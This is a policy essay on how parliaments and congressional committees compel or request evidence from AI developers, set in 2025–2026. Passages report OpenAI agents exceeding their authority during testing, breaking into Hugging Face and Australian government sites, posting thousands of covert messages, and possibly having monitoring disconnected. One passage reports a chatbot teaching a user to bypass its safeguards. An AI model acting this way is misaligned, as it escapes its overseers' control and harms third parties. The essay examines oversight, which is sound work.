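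Both men were American, but Parliament could compel Kramer because he was in London. He was also alone, with little time to take advice, and may have taken the threat of prison more seriously than a large company's lawyers would have. A similar order could reach a former OpenAI employee or contractor who visited London with company files. Parliament's protection does not apply abroad, so that person might still have to answer for the disclosure in an American court, as Kramer did.

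### Google DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco

Because Google DeepMind is based in London, a committee could order its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, or any of its researchers there to attend and to bring papers they hold. It is less clear whether a committee could obtain a file that a London employee can open but that Alphabet stores and controls in California. The company might argue that the employee had no authority to produce the file, and a committee would have trouble overruling it.

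OpenAI has a London office too, so a committee could summon its staff there. But the people who decide on releases and keep the incident logs mostly work in San Francisco. A policy manager in London could comply fully with a summons and truthfully say they had never seen the records. A committee could compel Sam Altman to attend only if he visited the UK.

Committees have so far preferred to ask companies to appear rather than compel them. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced an invitation to a hearing on 13 October 2026, although Koopman (2026) called it a summons in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*.

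OpenAI sent an executive to an Australian parliamentary inquiry without being compelled to. In September 2026 the prime minister revealed that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into government websites during testing in June, including the site of Medicare, the national health insurance system. A parliamentary committee was already examining AI. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Altman declined to appear, so the company flew in its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. Kwon apologised, said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' test activity back to November 2025, and supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

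Under a 1987 statute, either house of the Australian Parliament can imprison a person for contempt for up to six months or fine a company up to A$25,000. These penalties probably don't explain Kwon's trip. OpenAI had a reputation to repair in a country where AI developers want to build data centres and research labs, and the government was considering new regulation. OpenAI therefore had strong incentives to send somebody senior, but it could still choose whom to send.

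### Canada's summons power

Canada's constitution let its House of Commons inherit the privileges of the British one, and its committees can likewise send for persons, papers and records. If a witness refuses to attend or answer, the committee reports the matter to the House. The House has used this power more recently and more effectively than its British counterpart. In April 2024 it ordered Kristian Firth, a contractor on the government's ArriveCan travel app, to stand at the bar of the chamber after he declined to answer a committee's questions. The Speaker admonished him, and MPs then questioned him. He was the first private citizen called to the bar since 1913.

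The Canadian government's online news bill would make large platforms pay publishers for news, and in February 2023 Google confirmed that it was testing ways to block news for just under 4 per cent of its Canadian users. The Commons heritage committee demanded internal documents about the tests and voted to summon four Google executives: Sabrina Geremia and Jason Kee from the Canadian operation, and Kent Walker and Richard Gingras from the American one.

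Geremia and Kee testified in March. Walker and Gingras answered questions in April, although the committee could not have forced them to come from the United States. Google's large Canadian business probably helped persuade them, because a contempt finding would have been awkward for the staff who ran that business and would have strengthened the case for the bill. Google also wanted to argue this dispute in public, whereas a company has fewer reasons to appear when the subject is an internal safety failure.

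### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself. Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in 2025 over troubling posts, some of which described gun violence. OpenAI had not told the police before the killings.

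Canadian ministers took the lead. On 23 February Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, called OpenAI's safety representatives to Ottawa. The company came voluntarily, although the headline *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) suggests a legal order. The ministers of public safety, justice and culture joined Solomon at the meeting the next evening. Solomon said afterwards that there had been "of course a failure" (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). Ministers also threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its protocols (Osman, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*).

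OpenAI answered in a letter on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police. They had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed it, and the company found it only after her name became public.

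The letter promised several changes:

- direct points of contact with Canadian police, which the ministers had requested;
- stronger detection of banned users who open new accounts;
- periodic reviews of the thresholds that its automated systems use to flag violence;
- referrals to local helplines for users in distress.

OpenAI had made what was probably the most important change before the Ottawa meeting, so the ministers did not cause it, though they can take credit for making it public. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun to refine its criteria for contacting the police "several months ago", advised by experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer had to mention a target, means and timing for reviewers to identify a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

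Altman met Solomon by video on 4 March and agreed to let Canadian experts into OpenAI's safety office to help evaluate threats (CBC News, *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Canada's AI safety institute later began to examine the company's protocols, according to the headline of CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*. In April, Altman publicly apologised for not alerting the police (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026).

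Legislators mostly questioned the government. The whole Senate questioned the minister, Solomon, about AI on 14 April (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Commons industry committee did so on 15 June (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). They could ask what OpenAI had told him, but he could not tell them what the company had withheld from him, and they did not question OpenAI directly in either session.

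OpenAI's promises to the ministers were voluntary. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argued that Parliament had set no clear rules for AI companies whose systems detect potentially dangerous behaviour. In June the government proposed a digital safety bill that covers chatbots. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

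Carney was responding to reporting by the American magazine Mother Jones. The magazine had revealed some of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT and found that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its own safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. OpenAI's February letter had described how the company handled the account, but not what the chatbot had told her.

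British Columbia's privacy commissioner used a power that the federal ministers lacked to order OpenAI to produce documents. The company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). *OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner's Tumbler Ridge investigation* (Holliday, 2026) reports that the company sought to end the investigation into aspects of the shooting altogether. A parliamentary summons would be harder to challenge in this way, because Canadian courts generally do not review how Parliament uses its privileges.

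Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have also sued OpenAI in California, in 41 cases described in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If that is true, O'Leary's letter gave the ministers the company's conclusion but left out an important disagreement. On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the cases. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. It also wants to keep the thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT sealed.

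In February, a committee could have asked for the reviewers' recommendations and the messages. It probably could not have compelled OpenAI to provide them, because nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, according to the plaintiffs in McIntyre's report. The committee could have summoned any OpenAI representative it found in Canada and asked the company to send the reviewers voluntarily. If OpenAI had refused, MPs would at least have had the refusal on record while they considered the bill.

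### South Korea and the European Parliament

South Korea punishes absent witnesses through the ordinary courts, much as Britain's Committee of Privileges proposed. Each autumn, committees of the National Assembly audit the government's work and call company executives as witnesses. A witness who stays away without good reason can be imprisoned for up to three years or fined 10 million to 30 million won (roughly $7,000 to $20,000). In 2013 courts fined several heads of retail groups, including Lotte's Shin Dong-bin, for missing sessions in 2012. The fines are trivial for a billionaire, but a criminal trial is worse than an admonishment. The law works less well when a foreign company keeps the information abroad. In 2018 the head of Google Korea attended the audit but would not give the company's Korean revenue.

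The European Parliament cannot compel private companies to give evidence, even though the European Union has some of the world's most extensive AI law. It can set up committees of inquiry into breaches or poor administration of EU law, but these cannot summon company executives or punish those who stay away. Parliament has sought such powers for years, and member states' governments and the European Commission have resisted. Zuckerberg did come to Brussels in May 2018, but the members asked all their questions first, and he chose which to answer in the time left. When a company refuses to come, Parliament can ban its lobbyists from the building, as it did with Monsanto in 2017 and Amazon in 2024.

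## Testimony from company executives

A committee that questions an executive can get four kinds of evidence: a fact that was not public, a commitment about what the company will do, a statement of which laws the company would accept, or a refusal that reveals something. For example, Jason Kwon's testimony in Australia gave the committee a fact it could check (OpenAI's review of past agent tests) and a policy position (support for mandatory reporting).

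Policy positions are the easiest kind of testimony for a company to give, because an executive can state one without consulting company records and the company can later drop it without breaking a promise. Commitments are more useful if they are specific enough to check, such as a promise to publish a test report by March rather than to "take safety seriously". Refusals reveal more when the question is specific. A witness who declines to hand over a named document has usually confirmed that it exists. A broad question invites a broad reply, and the committee may struggle to show that the witness avoided it.

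### Altman's changing position on licensing

Sam Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He appeared under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside an IBM executive and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and suggested that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Senator John Kennedy then asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent auditors would check that developers met them.

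Under the proposal, developers would need a government licence and would have to stop if they lost it. Altman wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source researchers. Critics suspected that licensing would still protect OpenAI, because any newcomer that caught up would need the licensing agency's approval. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

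The testimony influenced legislators. In September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a legislative framework that included licensing by an independent oversight body. It never became law. OpenAI's conduct elsewhere gave reasons to doubt how much regulation it wanted. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften parts of the EU's AI Act. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and testing for the largest models, but no licence. Kwon argued in a letter to the bill's author that such rules should be federal and that the bill would slow innovation. His argument is compatible with Altman's call for a federal agency, though two former employees publicly contrasted the letter with Altman's testimony.

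Altman had reversed his position by 8 May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Asked about self-regulation, he said that some policy was good but could easily go too far, and that he feared this more "as I've learned more about how the world works". He wanted a single, light federal framework and said it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of state rules.

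OpenAI gave two main reasons for its position in this period. The first was the burden of conflicting state laws, from which it had asked the White House for relief in March 2025. That burden explains why a company would prefer federal rules, but not why OpenAI gave up on licensing, because the licence Altman proposed in 2023 was federal. The second was competition with China. Altman told the senators that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time", and a slow approval process could use up much of a short lead. The strength of this argument depends on how long approval would take, since a week's delay would matter little but a year's might eliminate the lead.

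In 2023 Altman testified to a subcommittee whose leaders from both parties were open to licensing. In 2025 the chair was Ted Cruz, who opposed prior approval, and President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. OpenAI also had much more revenue to lose from a delayed release. Altman may have sincerely changed his mind, or he may have said what had become useful to say, and we can't tell which from his testimony alone.

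In meetings in Washington in June 2026, Altman urged funding for model testing instead of mandatory approvals. A month later he published a plan for regulation, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.

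Altman has supported testing for most of this time, but he dropped the consequence for failing. Under his 2023 proposal, a developer whose model failed could lose its licence. If the government only pays for tests, a developer could still release a model after government testers found a dangerous capability, unless some other law stopped it. A senator who hears an executive endorse "independent testing" would learn more by asking who may block a release after a bad result.

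Altman recommended a licensing law in 2023 but did not promise to keep recommending it, so he has not broken a promise. Legislators can still use the transcripts to ask him what he has learned since, and his testimony makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a licensing regime is an extreme idea.

### The British hearing of 13 October 2026

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to give evidence together, and on 22 September UK Parliament published some of the questions that members might ask:

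- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent safety testing, or should the law require testing before release?
- Do they accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control may be failing?
- What prevents competition between companies or countries from producing a race to the bottom in safety, and which international requirements should be mandatory?

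Nearly all of the committee's questions ask for policy positions. The second, for instance, asks whether companies would accept a duty to report incidents. The committee could also have asked how many incidents of each type they had recorded in the past year. Publishing the questions gave the companies three weeks to rehearse, but it also left witnesses little excuse for not knowing the answers.

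The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four company witnesses on a single panel, scheduled for one hour. OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Anthropic sent his counterpart, Lord Booth-Smith. Meta sent Rob Sherman, its vice president for global policy, and Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, a senior director. The committee has 11 members, so if all of them attended and took equal turns, each had less than six minutes to question all four companies.

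The order of the panels was better designed than the timetable. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called the industry's tolerance for risk "catastrophically high". Members then put that evidence to the companies, which had to respond to specific people instead of a general worry. Officials and the head of the AI Security Institute (AISI) followed, so the committee could also compare the companies' description of their work with AISI against the institute's own.

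OpenAI's witness told MPs that more incidents of its models acting without permission might come to light, saying "I cannot assure the committee" on the subject (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). A week earlier, Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, though none as severe as those already known (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

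Three days after the hearing, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" and had not found or disclosed them until months after they happened. The rating does not necessarily contradict Altman, since a critical incident can be less severe than the attack on Hugging Face. But the committee should ask in writing whether OpenAI had already identified the four incidents when its witness testified on 13 October. If it had, either the company had not briefed him or he knew more than he told MPs. If OpenAI identified them only in the following three days, the statement "I cannot assure the committee" accurately reflected how little the company knew about its own agents.

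The week before, in Australia, Kwon had committed OpenAI to a position on mandatory incident reporting. That should have freed time in London for the details that decide whether such a duty would work, such as the deadline for a report, who receives it, and whether it covers models the company uses only internally. A duty to report incidents only once a company notices them would also have done little about the two critical incidents if OpenAI took months to notice them, so lawmakers would need to require monitoring as well.

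OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both endorsed independent tests in their July plans. The Massachusetts Senate has considered requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over that proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Companies that favour independent testing can still disagree about who should choose the tester, how often tests should take place and whether the law should require them.

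The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, saw a similar split in London. In a statement the day after the hearing, printed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), he described "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed for safety. He also said that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. Byrne was announcing a long inquiry and had an interest in making the problem sound urgent, so "disarray" may be an exaggeration. Still, disagreement among companies is useful to legislators because it undermines any claim that the whole industry considers a rule unworkable, and the company that supports the rule can explain what complying with it would cost.

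The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee finished its report within a month and published it on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, safety evidence before release, and any power to halt a model's deployment. It warns that as long as AISI depends on companies' goodwill, a developer can release a model the institute has never tested, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on when it disagrees with the institute about safety.

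The executives' influence on those conclusions is hard to judge. The committee had already raised mandatory testing and incident reporting in its September questions, so it suspected those gaps before any of them spoke. OpenAI's answer that it could not rule out further incidents probably strengthened the case for requiring companies to report them, rather than leaving disclosure to their discretion. But the conclusion did not depend on that answer, because MPs already knew that AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems.

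The committee later got a more informative refusal from Anthropic. On 27 November it wrote to the company about redactions in a report by the nonprofit METR, to which Anthropic had given internal data showing how far AI was speeding up its own research. Pip White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She declined to supply the missing passages, saying they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. MPs can put the same request to OpenAI and Google and compare the answers.

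### Google's witnesses

Google has usually sent policy and compliance staff to speak about AI. One of the earliest was Jen Gennai, its director of responsible innovation, who gave evidence to MPs in February 2023, three months before Altman's first Senate hearing. The Science and Technology Committee's transcript, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), lists her on a panel with executives from BT and Microsoft. Gennai led the team that reviewed Google's AI products against its ethical principles, so she was closer to the work than a lobbyist. Within a year, she had left that role and Google had split up her team. A company can reorganise its safety process soon after a witness has accurately described it, without telling the committee.

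In 2024, an Australian Senate committee on the adoption of AI tried to find out what personal data companies had used to train their models. In its final report that November, the committee complained that Google had declined to say which user data from its products and services it had used for training. Amazon had been similarly unforthcoming about Alexa, Kindle and Audible. The chair, Tony Sheldon, said watching the companies dodge questions was "like sitting through a cheap magic trick".

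Google had understandable reasons for caution. The composition of training data is a trade secret, and authors and artists were suing the company over it in the United States, where a careless answer could become evidence. But Google could have explicitly refused to answer for the same reasons. When a witness refuses because of litigation, senators can decide whether to insist or to ask for the answer in private, but a vague reply leaves them unsure whether Google used the data, did not know, or would not say.

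Meta's appearance before the same committee shows that more precise questions could draw out more information. Senators asked its global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, whether the company had trained AI on Australians' posts going back to 2007, and she at first rejected the suggestion. Senator David Shoebridge then put a narrower claim to her, which she could only confirm, deny or obviously refuse to answer: unless users had set their posts to private, Meta had collected all their public photos and text since 2007. Claybaugh replied, "Correct."

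The committee later recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI, with general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT explicitly listed as high-risk. The government did not adopt this recommendation. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

On 29 October 2025, Markham Erickson, a Google vice president for government affairs, testified to the US Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing about government pressure on technology companies to remove speech. Senator Marsha Blackburn instead asked him about false and defamatory claims that Google's AI had produced about a conservative activist. Erickson answered that such errors, known as hallucinations, were a recognised problem and that Google was "working hard to mitigate them". This was probably true, but he gave no error rate, date or commitment. Within days Blackburn wrote to Google's chief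 executive about the company's Gemma model, and Google withdrew it from its AI Studio website. Erickson's answer mattered mainly because Blackburn could quote it in her letter as inadequate.

### Are hearings theatre?

Sceptics say that executives attend hearings to appear contrite and that legislators attend to get on camera. The format gives them good reason to think so. In the US House, each member normally gets five minutes, and a practised witness can spend two of them saying how much they welcome the question. The next member often changes the subject. Policy staff can respond to any technical question by promising to check. Lawyers and consultants rehearse senior executives for days, and when several companies share a panel, each can wait for another to answer.

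OpenAI and Google executives have told legislators very little in person about the six kinds of fact that outsiders cannot see, such as raw test results and incident logs. The most revealing testimony about OpenAI's release decisions came from Zico Kolter in court, during the Musk lawsuit. A trial lawyer can question one witness for hours using the company's own documents. Congressional committees can come close to that only in a deposition.

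A hearing, unlike informal contact, puts a named person's words on the public record. In September 2023 the Senate's leaders invited the chief executives of OpenAI and Google, Sam Altman and Sundar Pichai, and other industry figures to a closed forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, said afterwards that everyone present had raised a hand when he asked whether government should help regulate the technology. Because there is no transcript, nobody outside the room can hold any of them to a particular kind of regulation. Altman's testimony four months earlier can still be used that way because he specified an agency, a threshold and a penalty.

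At the same hearing, Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman's offhand reply, "I have no equity in OpenAI," has also been remembered. In December 2024 he told an interviewer that he had a tiny amount through an old investment fund and had formerly held some through another. The sums were apparently trivial, and he may have meant only that he owned no shares directly. But unlike a speech about OpenAI's mission, the answer was short, factual and sworn, so critics could test it.

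Amazon's experience is the best evidence that testimony can have consequences for a technology company. In July 2019 its lawyer Nate Sutton told a House antitrust subcommittee that Amazon did not use individual sellers' data to compete with them. The following April the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had used such data to develop Amazon's own products. The House Judiciary Committee wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, that the earlier statements might have been false, and threatened to subpoena him if he refused to testify. He appeared in July 2020. Asked about the company's policy on sellers' data, he conceded, "I can't guarantee you that that policy has never been violated." In March 2022 the committee asked the Justice Department to investigate Amazon for possible obstruction of Congress. Amazon denied misleading anyone, and no public charges followed.

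Sutton's answer produced no criminal penalty, but it gave the committee grounds to bring in the chief executive and extract a significant concession. That required a precise statement, a newspaper with inside sources and a committee willing to return to the subject a year later. Amazon's denial would have stood if the committee had relied on the 2019 hearing alone.

Britain's business committee could do the same, since it plans to keep its AI inquiry open, track companies' commitments and revisit unanswered questions. MPs could recall Duff Gordon, or call a more senior OpenAI executive, and ask about the four incidents disclosed on 16 October. An engineer who had investigated one of the critical incidents would be a better witness, because MPs could ask when the company's monitoring first recorded it and why nobody acted for months.

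## Written questions and requests for documents

Letters suit technical subjects better than hearings do, because staff can draft precise questions and the company cannot avoid them by saying it needs to check with an engineer. However, its lawyers also get time to decide what to leave out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test went beyond their limits and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach gave Congress its best chance so far to try written questions on a frontier developer, and within two months Democrats and Republicans in both chambers had written to OpenAI about it.

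### The inquiries into the Hugging Face breach

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was the first to act. On 27 July, a spokesperson said that Sam Altman would meet Warner in Washington that week (The Standard, *OpenAI's Sam Altman, Nvidia's Huang to meet*), but would not give the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). A company may discuss matters in a private meeting that it would never put in a letter. But no account of this meeting is public, so other legislators could not build on it.

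On 31 July the two leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, the Republican Andy Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), focuses on OpenAI's apparent failure to detect and stop the agents in real time. It contains no numbered questions and no deadline. OpenAI had more reason to take this letter seriously than most, because Ogles belonged to the majority and his parent committee could issue subpoenas. There is no public record of whether the briefing took place.

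Fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 3 August asking it to preserve its records. Unlike individual legislators, they can open investigations under their states' laws and sue.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters on 10 August. One, with 29 signatures, went to Altman at OpenAI, and another went to the chief executive of Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations. The OpenAI letter contains 23 numbered questions and more than 30 sub-questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), and the Anthropic letter contains 17 questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) at one point seems to spread the 23 questions over both letters.

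The third letter asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Its signatories could not convene a hearing themselves because they were in the minority.

In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the disaster management subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He called OpenAI's handling of a test "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its own report (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). He asked 16 questions and requested internal communications, technical records and the reasoning behind executives' decisions (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

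Hawley had made a similar demand a year earlier, in a letter about chatbots' harm to children that he sent as part of a different subcommittee's inquiry (Office of Sen. Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). But he probably could not have subpoenaed OpenAI on his own authority in 2026, since he chairs neither the full committee nor its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. He will also lose his chairmanship on 3 January, and his successor may not continue the investigation.

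In a separate letter on the same day, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and acted without authorisation (Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked how the company failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites, and whether it had rejected any recommendation from its Safety and Security Committee. He could not compel an answer, but as the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, he could subpoena the same records if he becomes its chair in January.

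On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, urged Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). These agencies have more technical staff than any senator.

| Date (2026) | Sender | Power to compel | Request | Deadline | OpenAI's public response |
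|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Senator Warner | None as a minority member | A private meeting with Altman | None | None |
| 31 July | Ogles and Ramirez, House subcommittee leaders | Possible subpoena from the parent committee | A briefing | None | None |
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats | None as minority members | 23 questions and the logs | 24 August | A letter dated 31 August |
| 9 September | Senator Hawley, subcommittee chair | Probably none without other senators' support | 16 questions and a wide range of documents | 1 October | A statement to the press |
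| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal | None as a minority member | 7 questions, including requests for lists of incidents and websites | 24 September | None |
| 10 September | Senator Van Hollen | None as a minority member | Access for federal agencies | Immediate | A statement to the press |

### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI had already decided to publish an account of the breach when Ogles and Ramirez wrote, so their letters did not prompt it, though they may have influenced its contents. On 24 July, a week before the letters, a spokesperson promised a technical report "for everyone", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the 38-page report on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026).

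OpenAI's reply to Casar and his co-author, Doris Matsui, was a week late. Casar's 2 September response dates the company's letter to 31 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) mistakenly dates OpenAI's letter to 2 September.

OpenAI did not supply the logs. In most of its reply, it referred the legislators to public material: a conference presentation, its own blog post, a short outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from two other companies. It also said that engineers were building automated shutdown procedures for models that misbehave. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had already described that work in its August report.

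Casar (2026) wrote back to OpenAI, "Your response was insufficient," listed nine groups of unanswered questions and set a new deadline of 15 September. No second reply is public. He complained that Anthropic had also withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions (Office of Rep. Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). If one company had released its logs, the other would have found it much harder to justify withholding its own.

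Casar may have made it easier for OpenAI to refuse by asking it to release the logs publicly, despite the security risk. OpenAI might also have refused a confidential inspection, but it would have needed a better reason.

Hawley and Blumenthal have publicly received even less. As of early December, no written reply to either senator is public, although OpenAI may have answered them privately. After Hawley and Van Hollen wrote, an OpenAI spokesperson told the press that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, but Hawley's main complaint was about what that report left out.

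### Which hidden facts the questions sought

The House Democrats' letter covers most kinds of information that outsiders cannot see. Readers can use Casar's follow-up of 2 September to compare the letter's questions with what OpenAI had disclosed by then.

| Hidden fact | What the House Democrats asked for | What OpenAI had disclosed by 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| What unreleased models can do | The models' names and abilities, how OpenAI had classified their risks, and who had decided | A description of the main model, but not how the company had classified the models involved |
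| Raw test results | The task prompt, scoring incentives and the models' written reasoning | Descriptions of the prompt and scoring, but not the originals |
| Incident logs | The logs, a timeline, and a count of other unauthorised actions in the past year | A detailed timeline, but no logs or count |
| Security | How OpenAI monitored the agents, and whether anyone had disconnected monitoring in earlier tests | Weaknesses in its test environment and monitoring, but nothing about the reported disconnections |
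| Decisions to release | Whether forthcoming models were related to those in the breach and would undergo new safety tests | Plans for stronger safeguards, but no full record of its decisions |
| Money, staff and computing power spent on safety | Nothing | Not applicable |

OpenAI was most forthcoming about the timeline. The Democrats had asked whether it identified the breach before or after Hugging Face did, and its report showed that it was after. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's report also said that one of its teams had seen an agent go online without permission in late May but had not understood the implications. Hawley based his charge of recklessness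 largely on facts that OpenAI had published itself.

OpenAI was much less willing to give totals. The legislators asked how many times in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its authority, for example by entering a system it had no permission to access. They also asked how many of these events the company had reported to a government, an affected company or the public. OpenAI could have answered with two numbers, without revealing trade secrets or helping attackers.

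OpenAI may not have known the numbers, since its review of past agent activity was still under way in October. If so, it could have told the House Democrats in August that the count was incomplete and when it expected to finish. They had asked in their last question what OpenAI still did not know.

OpenAI could also have stated the models' classification in a line or two. The legislators asked for the rating under the Preparedness Framework, its date, the person responsible, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. The answers would have let them check whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. Casar was still asking for those answers in September.

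The Democrats had asked OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. Its reply did not mention warnings that two employees had reportedly given executives months earlier, according to a later letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A committee that asks the same question in January, when a knowingly false answer could be a crime, will be in a stronger position, particularly if it also asks for the warnings themselves and the executives' responses.

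Blumenthal's letter went further on release decisions, asking why OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after acknowledging that it was harder to monitor. He also requested copies of any Safety and Security Committee recommendations that the company had rejected. Those would show who had objected to a decision and on what grounds, information that executives rarely volunteer at hearings.

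Neither Blumenthal nor the House Democrats asked what OpenAI spends on safety, how many people work on it or how much computing power they get. This is surprising, because a shortage of staff or computing power could help explain why monitoring failed. Five senators had asked about computing power two years earlier.

### What became of OpenAI's promises to senators in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. By May 2024 the leaders of the team responsible had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received close to the promised share.

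Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Angus King and Warner wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter* gives their deadline as 13 August. Their questions included whether OpenAI would honour its computing pledge, let government agencies test its next major model before release, and stop using agreements that prevented former employees from criticising it.

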